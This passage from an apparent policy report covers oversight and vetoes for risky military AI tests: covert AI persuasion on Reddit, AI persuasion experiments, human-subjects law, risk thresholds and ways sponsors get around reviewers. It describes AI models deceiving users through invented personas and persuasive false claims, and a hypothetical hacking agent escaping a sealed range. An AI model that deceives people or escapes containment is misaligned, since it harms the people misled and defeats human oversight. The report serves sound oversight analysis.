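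The researchers said in their summary that a university ethics committee had approved the study, but the university described a weaker role. Its spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that the committee had reviewed a project on political polarization, and that the work on online forums was one of its four studies. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. But the university said that the committee's decisions were "not legally binding", so the committee could not have forbidden the trial.

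The committee could do little afterwards either. The moderators reported that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. They had asked the university to block publication. It replied that it had no power to do so, and that blocking publication would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the findings important. The researchers later decided not to publish.

The university's view of the risks is reasonable if it counts only harm to individuals, since nobody has reported lasting injury to a user. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell University, was more worried about the forum, whose users could no longer assume that they were arguing with people. An ethics committee that looks only for trauma in individual readers will miss this damage.

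The committee had only a right to be consulted. The moderators could have removed the comments and banned the accounts, but nobody told them about the trial in time. The moderators said the researchers had switched from arguments based on users' values to personalized ones without consulting the committee again. As with a retrained drone, the committee's opinion on the first version did not cover the version the researchers used.

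### AI against expert persuaders

Researchers can answer many of the same questions by studying volunteers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities, and first released the work as a preprint in June.

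In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI model or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated. The AI models moved opinions 8.2 points further than members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI model raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers.

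The models' advantage over the debaters seems to have come from the length and speed of their replies, since it vanished when the researchers held both to a debater's level. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants rated partners who made more inaccurate claims as hardly less honest. A reviewer therefore cannot count on subjects to protect themselves by spotting errors.

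Among participants who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the models no longer had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

All participants gave informed consent, although nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI model. They could end the conversation after the second exchange. An Oxford ethics committee and a board inside the UK AI Security Institute both approved the research. The institute also funded the work, so the Oxford committee was the more independent reviewer, though several researchers belonged to the university. The team kept most of the transcripts private, partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models.

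These experiments weaken the claim that only a covert trial can show whether AI persuades people, because participants can agree to the research without learning which partner is the AI. However, the people in these experiments were paid for their attention, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that those conditions are hard to reproduce outside a paid study.

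### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US military secretly ran fake social media accounts that posed as Filipinos and disparaged Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine, according to Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). The Philippines was suffering badly from the disease, and Sinovac was the first vaccine available there. The campaign was an influence operation, not a test, and published accounts do not describe it as using AI.

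The military's psychological operations centre in Tampa, Florida, ran the campaign. The Pentagon overrode strong objections from senior American diplomats in the region. People involved told Reuters that it disregarded the possible effects on innocent Filipinos. "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective," one officer said.

A few years earlier, the diplomats could have stopped it. The Pentagon had reportedly needed an embassy's agreement for psychological operations in peacetime, until a secret order in 2019 let commanders bypass the State Department when they were competing with China or Russia. The order left diplomats with a right to be consulted instead of a veto, and because it was secret, the public could not object to the change.

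Nobody knows how many people turned down a vaccine because of the campaign. Vaccination in the Philippines was slow, but supplies were short and an earlier scandal over a dengue vaccine had already damaged trust. Without a control group, even the planners could not separate the campaign's effect from these other causes. A well-designed covert trial would measure that effect, but it would put its subjects at similar risk if its messages were equally harmful.

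### The human subjects veto

Test C faces the strongest civilian-style veto in American military testing if a Pentagon agency pays for it as research. Part 219 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires an institutional review board, a committee that reviews research on human subjects, to approve most such work before it starts. CustomsMobile's *Protection of Human Subjects* still listed the part as current in August 2026. DoD Instruction 3216.02 adds military requirements and last changed in July 2025, according to Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A*.

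Test C has human subjects. Under the regulation, communicating with someone is an interaction, and altering a person's surroundings for research is an intervention. People are human subjects if researchers collect information about them through either one.

The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. It must give written reasons for a rejection and let the researcher respond. The institution's officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that the board has not. A laboratory commander who wants Test C therefore cannot overrule a rejection, and the agency cannot lawfully spend federal money on the study without the required approval.

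The board can also stop a study if researchers break its conditions or a subject suffers unexpected serious harm. Researchers must get its approval before they change an approved study, except to remove an immediate hazard. The Zurich team's reported switch to personalized arguments would have broken that rule.

The regulation does not specify who appoints the board, but it is usually the institution doing the research, such as a university, a company or a military laboratory. The board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest cannot take part in a review, but on a five-member board, four may work for the researcher's employer.

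The sponsor may also have some influence over which board reviews the study. When several American institutions collaborate on a project, they normally rely on one board, which the funding agency either names or accepts after the lead institution proposes it. One experienced board member can approve some low-risk studies alone, but only the full board can reject them.

Contractors face a second check. The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2009) sets out a contract clause that requires them to follow part 219 and gives a role to a human research protection official designated by the head of the relevant Pentagon agency. Duke University (2026) lists DARPA among the bodies whose research must follow the military rules. Individual services may add further rules, and the U.S. Air Force's *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (2024),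 for example, introduced a section on AI.

### Why Test C needs consent

Under the general regulation, a board can waive consent if a study involves no more than minimal risk, would be impracticable without the waiver, and does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must also inform subjects afterwards. The Zurich researchers might have tried to meet these conditions, but it would be hard to claim that inventing a rape victim to win an argument did not affect users' rights.

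Pentagon money comes with a stricter condition. Section 980 of Title 10 forbids spending it on research with a human being as an experimental subject unless the person gives informed consent in advance or, if the research is meant to benefit that person, a legal representative does. The Pentagon applies this rule to interactions whose main purpose is to collect data on their effect, which describes Test C exactly. A board may not waive consent for such research, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Department of Defense (DoD) Requirements for the Conduct of Human Subjects Research*. The Secretary of Defense can waive the rule under section 980, but only for developing medical products that the armed forces need.

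A board would therefore have to reject the covert version of Test C, even if every member thought it harmless and important. A version with volunteers could go ahead, and the testers could still withhold some details if the volunteers agreed to that beforehand.

The regulation tells the board not to weigh the possible long-range effects of applying what the research teaches, though many people would consider these the most serious danger. The board could refuse a study because it might distress the volunteers, but not because the military might later use the results to mislead voters abroad. The rules on risk also focus on the subjects, so a board may pay little attention to a friend who receives a message that a subject forwards.

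### Activities that do not count as research

The regulation defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and expressly includes testing and evaluation. Test C should reveal something about AI persuasion in general, so a sponsor would have a weak argument that it only wants to know whether one message works for one campaign.

A wider gap is the exclusion of authorized operational activities that support defence, intelligence and other national security missions. Each agency decides which of its activities qualify. The exclusion would presumably have covered the vaccine campaign, so no board had to consider Filipinos' health. A sponsor could be tempted to describe Test C as an operational activity too.

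The agency head also makes the final decision on whether the regulation covers an activity, and can waive it for particular research if other procedures satisfy the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of research ethics. A waiver normally requires published reasons and advance notice to the office responsible for protecting research subjects. The regulation requires neither when the agency head decides that an activity is operational. Waiving the regulation would not remove the consent requirement in section 980, because that requirement is statutory.

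### Propaganda aimed at Americans

If the users in Test C are Americans, the sponsor also faces a legal problem under Section 2241a of Title 10, which forbids the Pentagon to spend money on "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" unless another law specifically authorizes it. The section does not define propaganda, but the Government Accountability Office has long applied similar bans to covert propaganda, which is government material that hides its source from the audience. Posts by invented users closely match that description.

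The sponsor would answer that its purpose is research. That defence is weak if the posts push real people towards a position on a real issue, but much stronger if the subjects are volunteers who know that the Pentagon is paying for the study. A Pentagon lawyer who receives a proposal for the covert study can object to both the lack of consent and the propaganda.

Other well-known limits are less useful here. The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948, often described as a general ban on domestic propaganda, still restricts attempts to influence American opinion by the State Department and the government's foreign broadcasters, but not by the Pentagon. Another law forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media, but the legal definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities, so Pentagon lawyers could argue that the ban does not apply.

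None of these laws protects a foreign audience. They may not stop spillover either, because a post written for Filipinos can reach Americans unintentionally. The laws are also hard to enforce, since a reader who never learns who wrote a post cannot complain about it.

### How many minds Test C could change

If the messages in Test C reach 50,000 people and have a 2-point effect, meaning that 2 more people in every 100 hold the opinion than otherwise would have, the test changes 1,000 minds. This is different from an average shift of 2 points on a 100-point scale, which could mean that everybody moved slightly and nobody changed sides. A reviewer should ask which measure the sponsor's forecast uses.

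Afterwards the sponsor publishes a correction. If it reaches 60% of those people and undoes half the effect among them, the number of minds still changed is:

1,000 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 700

This assumes that the correction reaches the people who were persuaded as easily as everyone else. If it reaches only 30% of them, perhaps because they distrust its source, 850 remain persuaded.

If each reader shares the message with *s* new people on average, and they do the same, the total audience grows to 50,000/(1 − *s*), by the same sum as for the spread of a hacking agent. The table assumes that copies persuade as well as the original, and that the correction reaches only people in the original sample because the sponsor does not know who received the copies.

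| New people reached per reader (*s*) | Total audience | Minds changed | Still changed after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 0.2 | 62,500 | 1,250 | 950 |
| 0.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,700 |
| 0.8 | 250,000 | 5,000 | 4,700 |

The real figures could be lower, because people often share messages with friends who already agree, or higher, because people tend to trust their friends.

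Time may undo more of the effect than the correction does. If the effect faded as much as the AI models' effect did in the British experiments, only about 150 of the original 1,000 people would still hold the changed opinion after several months. But those experiments measured opinions about policy, and a belief can do lasting damage before it fades. For example, someone who believes the message may refuse a vaccine during an outbreak and die.

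The count also gives every changed mind equal weight, although persuading a thousand people to distrust an effective medicine may harm them and persuading them to prefer a different postage stamp design does not. The reviewer therefore needs to see the messages as well as the numbers. Approving a few samples is not enough, because an AI model can write a new message for each user. The sponsor should limit the model to claims that someone has checked, or have a person read every message before it goes out.

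### Safer designs

If about half the population already holds the opinion, a trial with 9,800 volunteers in each of two groups has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect at the usual statistical standard, so the sponsor doesn't need 50,000 unwitting users. Only one group would see the messages, so about 200 people would change their minds, and the testers would know how to contact all of them.

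A more sensitive measure needs fewer people. Suppose the testers record opinions on a 100-point scale before and after, and the changes have a standard deviation of 15 points. About 900 volunteers per group would be enough to detect an average shift of 2 points.

The sponsor can put these volunteers on a private copy of a social network, where they can share posts with each other but not with outsiders. The test would still show which messages persuade people, how they compare with messages by human writers, and which spread within the group. If the messages concern an invented country or product, volunteers cannot leave with a false belief about a real one. The testers can explain the test at the end, then check a few weeks later whether the explanation worked.

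Some questions can be answered without new subjects. OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness using a downloaded copy of discussions from r/ChangeMyView, an approach the forum's moderators contrasted with the Zurich trial. The sponsor could have a model reply to old posts and pay volunteers to judge the replies, without posting anything to the forum.

These designs would not show whether busy users notice one message among hundreds, or whether a platform would catch the fake accounts. The sponsor could test detection with the platform's permission, using accounts that talk only to each other. One of the moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand.

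If the sponsor still insists on unwitting users, the reviewer should ask what decision depends on the extra realism. A sponsor that wants to defend troops against hostile propaganda can probably rely on the volunteers. They pay closer attention than ordinary users, so the test is more likely to exaggerate the threat than to miss it. A sponsor that needs to know exactly how many real users it can deceive is probably planning an influence operation and should have to seek approval for one.

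## Setting the threshold for refusal

A reviewer who can veto a test and has an estimate of its harm must still decide how much harm is too much. Four common ways to decide are to apply a fixed numerical cap, send greater risks to more senior officials for signature, weigh the test's value against its harm, or refuse anything on a list of forbidden tests. The choice matters because the same flight of Test A can fail under one rule and pass easily under another.

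### A fixed numerical cap

Under a cap, the reviewer refuses any test whose estimated harm exceeds a set number, such as Standard 321's limit of 0.0001 expected casualties per mission. The reviewer needs to know how likely an accident is and how many people it would hurt, but not what the test is for. The cap's main strength is that the sponsor of Test A cannot get a higher limit by arguing that the army badly needs the drones. This favours the people in the town, who have no part in the discussion.

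A cap also favours whoever produces the estimate. If the first calculation gives 0.0002, the sponsor can revise the assumptions until the answer halves, and the reviewer may struggle to tell whether the revisions are justified. The sponsor can also split the work into, say, ten missions at 0.00009 each. All ten would pass, although together they expose the public to nine times the limit for one mission. A second cap on the whole series would prevent this.

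The method fails when nobody has a credible number, as in Test B. A cap also ignores benefits, so it can block a test that would save many lives but is slightly over the limit.

### A scale of signatures

MIL-STD-882E is the main American example of a scale that requires more senior officials to sign off on greater risks. Applying it takes only a risk rating and a list of officials.

Such a scale has no level of risk at which a test must be refused. It assigns every level, including the highest, to an official who may accept it. Suppose the sponsor of Test A plans to use live warheads with no flight termination system, and engineers rate the risk as high. The proposal goes to the top acquisition official of the military service. If the danger were ten times greater, it would go to the same official, who would still be free to approve or refuse it. Two officials could both follow the procedure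 correctly and reach opposite decisions.

The scale favours the sponsor, because the people who sign are responsible for buying weapons. One advantage for everyone else is that a named person has to take responsibility. But senior officials are busy and know less about the details, and the delay in reaching them gives a program office a reason to rate a risk just below the level that needs their signature.

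The simplest fix is to add a level to the risk scale that nobody may accept. People could then sign off only on tests below that level.

### Weighing value against harm

Weighing requires the most information, because the reviewer needs to estimate the benefit as well as the harm and express both in comparable units. A test is valuable when its result changes what somebody does:

Value of a test = chance that the result changes a decision × gain from the better decision

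Suppose Test A has a 20% chance of revealing a fault, and fixing that fault would save five soldiers' lives. The test would then save one life on average. Without a termination system, the swarm would cause 0.0025 expected casualties, so the benefit is 400 times the harm even if every casualty dies. Test A would easily pass a comparison of benefit and harm, although its risk is 25 times Standard 321's limit. It would still pass if the sponsor had exaggerated the benefit a hundredfold.

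Weighing a test's benefit against its danger favours sponsors, because they estimate the benefit and can often keep their reasons secret. The Supreme Court's sonar decision shows how readily judges accept such estimates from the military. Weighing also allows a large benefit to soldiers to justify endangering townspeople who gain little from the test and never agreed to it.

The method is more useful for choosing between versions of a test. If a termination system cuts the expected casualties to 0.000025 and the test stays equally informative, flying without one adds danger and yields no extra information. The reviewer should therefore compare the proposal with the best safer alternative rather than with no test at all.

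Some people doubt that anyone can estimate such chances for new AI systems. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. The engineers who warned about *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers often have to use imprecise, contested figures based on experts' judgement. That is a good argument for making a rough estimate, because refusing and approving both have consequences. But a reviewer's decision should not depend on the estimate being accurate to within a factor of ten.

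### A list of forbidden tests

A reviewer applying a list needs only facts about the test, such as what the weapon carries, where it will fly or whether the subjects have consented. The 1963 treaty against nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and the consent requirement in section 980 of Title 10 both work this way.

Outsiders can check whether a sponsor has obeyed a list without seeing a secret risk calculation. A list also helps a junior reviewer facing a general, because the reviewer can point to the rule instead of having to win an argument about probability.

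However, a list does not cover dangers its writers did not foresee, and sponsors can work around its wording, as the Air Force did when it aimed its anti-satellite missile at stars. It can also forbid harmless tests that fit the description. A ban on testing hacking agents with a live connection to outside networks would be easy to apply, but a ban on "dangerous hacking agents" would restart the argument about what is dangerous.

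| Rule | What the reviewer must know | Whom it favours | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical cap | Chance and size of the harm | People exposed to the test, if the estimate is honest | No credible number; many small tests |
| Scale of signatures | Risk rating and who may sign | The sponsor | It never requires a refusal |
| Weighing | Benefit and harm, in comparable units | The sponsor, who estimates the benefit | Inflated benefits; harm to people who gain nothing |
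| Forbidden list | Facts about the test | Outsiders and junior reviewers | New dangers and clever wording |

A reviewer can use all four in sequence. The reviewer should check a test against the list first, then the cap, and weigh only the versions that pass both. A named official then signs for the remaining risk. This order keeps a large claimed benefit from justifying a test that is forbidden or over the cap.

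### Whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere

These rules are hardest to apply to a disaster that would kill everyone but seems almost impossible. The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb faced this problem in 1942. Edward Teller asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause others, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

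Robert Oppenheimer, who soon headed the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, according to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, checked Teller's idea and found the reaction extremely unlikely. In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. The project continued, and its scientists exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945.

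The famous figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who wrote that she had talked to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been "more than approximately three in one million", and calculation showed it to be slightly below that limit.

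The attribution is weak. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and casts doubt on how much of the interview took place. The recollection Ord quotes contains no number. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, who had not seen Bethe's calculations, and that ignition was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probability. The figure has also changed in the retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller than the original.

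Compton may have had some limit in mind, but a reviewer should not cite 3 in a million as a precedent for acceptable risk. A 3-in-a-million chance of killing all of the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 equals nearly 7,000 expected deaths, about 70 million times Standard 321's limit for a single mission.

The physics is much better documented than the number. In August 1946, a year after Trinity, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote a Los Alamos report known as LA-602. They compared the energy fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Wherever they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made ignition more likely. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, by a factor of about 1.6 at the worst one. No bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature.

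The three physicists thought an unlimited reaction was very unlikely, but did not claim to have ruled out every way it could spread. They called for more work because their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. The report remained classified until 1973, according to Nautilus. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory reassessed the question later that decade and again concluded that neither the air nor the sea could ignite.

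Ord credits the wartime scientists with checking, but criticizes how they did it. Secrecy prevented outside review, and the people doing the calculations wanted their country to have the bomb. He also points to the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers expected an explosion of about 5 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, but it supplied more energy than the form they were counting on.

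The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Castle Bravo designers were making a best estimate, whereas LA-602 deliberately exaggerated the danger. But pessimistic numbers do not protect against a reaction that everyone has left out of the calculation, as happened in 1954. Ord suggests that one group could have argued as strongly as possible against going ahead, and a separate team could have analysed the problem from the beginning. A secret AI test could include both, because neither requires publication.

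### When the safety calculation may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take a very small estimate of risk at face value. A safety report that puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion gives that chance only on the assumption that its argument is sound. The real risk has two parts:

Chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

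Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and that disaster would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of 1 in a million to the report's own estimate of about 1 in a billion. The total risk is therefore about 1 in a million, a thousand times what the report found. Refining the original calculation would hardly help, because the total would still be about 1 in a million even if the report had put the risk at 1 in a trillion.

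Particle physicists have offered much smaller numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one said in a talk that the chance of a black hole from the Large Hadron Collider destroying the Earth was below 10^−40. That figure leaves out the chance that the physicist had made a mistake, which was far larger.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received the scrutiny that those in leading journals get. They also discuss a safety analysis for another particle collider, whose argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. That collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in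 its safety argument. They repaired the gap and still found the risk tiny.

The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table varies this chance and keeps the other two numbers the same.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
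| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |

A mistake is often as likely to have made an estimate too high as too low, but an estimate of 1 in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Critics can also object that no sponsor could ever prove a test safe, because every argument might be flawed. Ord and colleagues answer that independent arguments reduce this problem, because a disaster would then require all of them to fail. Bethe gave one such argument for the atomic bomb in an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online in 2020. He compared the material around a bomb with the inside of stars, where nuclear reactions are very slow even though conditions favour them more. An arithmetic error in LA-602 would not affect that comparison.

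A third objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. The reply is that no known mechanism connects the two, so holding on to the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, and the risks cancel out. A hacking agent, by contrast, could cause harm through a known mechanism, by spreading through real networks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* considers a similar complaint, that people could block anything by claiming a large enough disaster, and answers that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny. That answer helps only if the claims are credible, so a reviewer should still ask anyone who objects to a test to explain how the harm would happen.

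Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of 1 in a billion is right, the remaining 10% raises the total to about 1 in 10 million.

By this reasoning, a cap on expected casualties is unworkable for a disaster that would kill everyone. With 8 billion people alive, Standard 321's limit of 0.0001 expected casualties would require the chance of disaster to be below about 1 in 80 trillion, and no safety argument is that reliable. A reviewer should instead ask for at least two independent safety arguments, prepared by people who do not work for the sponsor, and refuse the test without them. Kennedy's Memorandum 235 made part of this possible by letting the science adviser carry out an independent study.

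The same reasoning applies to smaller dangers. Suppose the sponsor of Test B calculates that the agent has a 1 in a million chance of escaping from its sealed range. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that somebody has left a connection open, and a 1 in 10 chance that the agent would then find it, the chance of escape is actually about 1 in 1,000. Checking for open connections would therefore do more good than repeating the calculation.

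### How many people should hold a veto

A reviewer can also be wrong, and the effect of adding reviewers depends on whether each of them can start a test or only stop one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when each member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the group will take it more often than it should. This happens even if all the members mean well, because one overly optimistic member is enough for the step to be taken. The name "unilateralist's curse" echoes the "winner's curse" at auctions, where, as Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

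Suppose that five bodies can each run a harmful test without the others' agreement, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the test has a 41% chance of going ahead. A sponsor who can take Test A to any of five ranges is therefore more likely to get it approved than if only one range could run it.

Giving several bodies a veto makes it more likely that a sound test will be blocked. If five independent bodies each wrongly veto a sound test 10% of the time, they block it 41% of the time, because one veto is enough. In return, harmful tests rarely go ahead. If each body also wrongly approves a harmful test 10% of the time, all five approve it only once in 100,000 cases.

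According to Ord, Bostrom and colleagues recommend that the group vote or use the middle estimate. If the five bodies decide by majority, they make the wrong decision less than 1% of the time for either kind of test. Three physicists used a similar method in March 1939 to decide whether to publish evidence that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Leo Szilard and Teller opposed publication, and Enrico Fermi, who favored it, accepted the majority's view. The vote did not bind anyone else, and a French team published its own results that spring. A sponsor from another military service or country can likewise ignore a vote it took no part in.

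*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects to Bostrom and colleagues' advice to defer to the group, noting that they concede history does not clearly support it. People acting alone have done a lot of good, for instance by publishing discoveries that others wanted to suppress. But the objection is weaker for a test that can injure people who have not agreed to it, especially since a sponsor can usually revise a rejected plan and try again.

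All these figures assume that the reviewers' errors are independent. In practice, all five may read the same risk estimate from the sponsor or report to the same minister. Suppose a fault in the sponsor's file misleads all five in 5% of cases, and each reviewer makes enough other mistakes to bring its total error rate to 10%.

| Arrangement of five bodies | Mistake | Independent errors | About half of each body's errors shared | All errors shared |
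|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can run the test | Harmful test goes ahead | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| Any one can veto the test | Sound test blocked | 41% | 28% | 10% |
| Any one can veto the test | Harmful test goes ahead | 0.001% | 5% | 10% |
| Majority vote | Wrong decision on either kind of test | 0.9% | 5% | 10% |

Shared errors make several vetoes less obstructive, but they also remove most of the protection. If their errors are independent, five offices with vetoes let through one in 100,000 harmful tests. If a fault in the file they review can mislead all five, they let through one in 20. Adding a sixth office that reviews the same file would barely improve that figure, but giving one of the five its own engineers and data could improve it a lot.

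The right number of veto holders also depends on how many sound tests the government is willing to lose. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 proposals are harmful, and that each veto holder independently misjudges 10% of the harmful proposals and 10% of the sound ones. One veto holder lets through 10 harmful tests and blocks 90 sound ones. Adding a second reduces the harmful tests to 1 but raises the blocked sound ones to 171, which is 9 more sound tests blocked for each additional harmful test stopped. Adding a third blocks 81 more sound tests for each additional harmful one stopped.

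For most dangerous tests, two veto holders with separate evidence are a reasonable choice. A third is worth having if the harm could spread without limit. Officials with other concerns, such as cost or data quality, can have a right to be consulted.

### A procedure for deciding

A reviewer can combine these ideas in five steps, and should write down the answer to each before the test starts.

1. State what decision the test would improve, and describe the safest alternative that would provide most of the same evidence.
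2. Put an upper limit on the harm from the whole series of tests, not only the first run.
3. List what nobody knows, including how the sponsor's safety argument could be wrong.
4. Refuse the test if the law forbids it, if the harm exceeds the cap or if nobody can put a credible limit on the harm. If changes would solve the problem, make them conditions. Otherwise approve it.
5. Name the events that would reopen the decision, and the person who must report them.

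The table applies these steps to the three invented tests.

| | Test A: armed drone swarm | Test B: hacking agent | Test C: persuasive messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Shows whether 50 drones can coordinate in realistic conditions | Shows which defended computers the agent can enter | Shows whether AI messages change opinions |
| Safer alternative | Dummy warheads, and batteries too small to reach the town | A physically separate range with copies of common tools | Volunteers on a private copy of a social network |
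| Limit on the harm | 0.0025 expected casualties per flight, or 0.000025 with a termination system, if the escape rate is right | No useful limit with a live connection | About 1,000 changed minds among 50,000 readers, or more if they share the messages |
| Main unknowns | How often the software strays, and whether the drones fail together | How far an escape would spread, and whether the range is really sealed | Who receives copies, and how much trust the users lose |
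| Decision | Approve with conditions | Approve on a sealed range; refuse a live connection | Refuse the covert version; approve one with volunteers |
| What reopens it | Retraining, more drones or any boundary crossing | A new model, any change to the range or any contact outside it | New kinds of message, distress among volunteers or a leak |

For Test A, a termination system appears to be enough, but only if each drone has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving the range. The sponsor cannot yet demonstrate this. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that the true rate is 1 in 10, the expected casualties rise to about 0.00027, nearly three times Standard 321's limit. The range commander should therefore require batteries too small to carry a drone to the town, even with a strong tailwind, and keep the termination system as a second barrier. The sponsor would lose some flying time but could still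 fly all 50 drones together. If it insists on longer flights, it should find a larger range.

Test B depends on whether someone independent of the range's builders has confirmed that the range is sealed. Weighing benefits against harms would not settle whether to allow a live connection, because the sponsor could always claim that the knowledge was worth more than an unknown amount of harm.

The covert version of Test C is on the forbidden list because Section 980 prohibits it, so the institutional review board does not need to ask how many of the 1,000 people would return to their old opinion after a correction. If the board approves a version with volunteers and messages about an invented country or product, it should ask to review the plan again before the sponsor uses messages about real ones, because people can continue to believe a false claim about a real vaccine even after the explanation.

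A refusal should also state what would reopen it. The sponsor of Test A could ask for longer flights after the drones have flown thousands of hours over empty land without a change to the model. The sponsor of Test B could return with strong evidence that an escape would die out, checked by people who did not build the agent. New evidence would not be enough to reopen the covert version of Test C, because Congress would have to change the law.

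## How refusals are waived or avoided

A sponsor can usually get around a veto without defying it. It can ask a higher authority to waive the requirement, use a deadline to hurry the reviewer, keep the important facts secret, call the test something else, or move it to another range or contractor. A veto can also fail without any effort by the sponsor if the office that holds it has lost the staff who read the plans. All of these, including the loss of staff, leave traces in the paperwork.

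| How the veto fails | What a reviewer or auditor would see |
|---|---|
| Waiver | A required document is missing, or the file says "not applicable" |
| Deadline | Approvals bunch up just before the limit, often as interim approvals that nobody revisits |
| Loss of staff | Plans come back approved without questions, and programs drop off the office's list |
| Secrecy | The reviewer receives a conclusion but not the analysis behind it |
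| Relabelling as use | The plan still sets out what to measure, but the sponsor calls it a deployment or pilot |
| Another sponsor or contractor | The same model and plan arrive under a new name, with no mention of an earlier refusal |

These traces justify asking questions but don't prove misconduct. A safety release may be missing because someone with the authority to waive it did so for a good reason.

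### The Barrier Removal Board

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) that orders officials to eliminate "blockers to data sharing", network authorizations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring "and other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The words "and other policies" suggest that the testing rules are themselves among the blockers, and most commentators have read the order that way. It could also mean that officials should remove whatever obstructs testing, which would help testers.

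The strategy requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael, to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and has "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". If the board cannot remove an obstacle, it can send the matter to the Deputy Secretary, according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an official account of a speech Hegseth gave that month.

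Michael's position makes the board less independent than it might look. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer, who oversees the responsible use of AI, has reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering instead of the Deputy Secretary since August 2025. Michael therefore promotes new AI, supervises the office that writes the guidance on using it responsibly, and runs the board that can waive testing rules.

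Most of the checks on dangerous tests are Pentagon policy, so the word "non-statutory" covers them. But the board cannot waive some non-statutory requirements, because they come from the President or from a regulation with its own waiver procedure.

| Check | Could the board waive it? |
|---|---|
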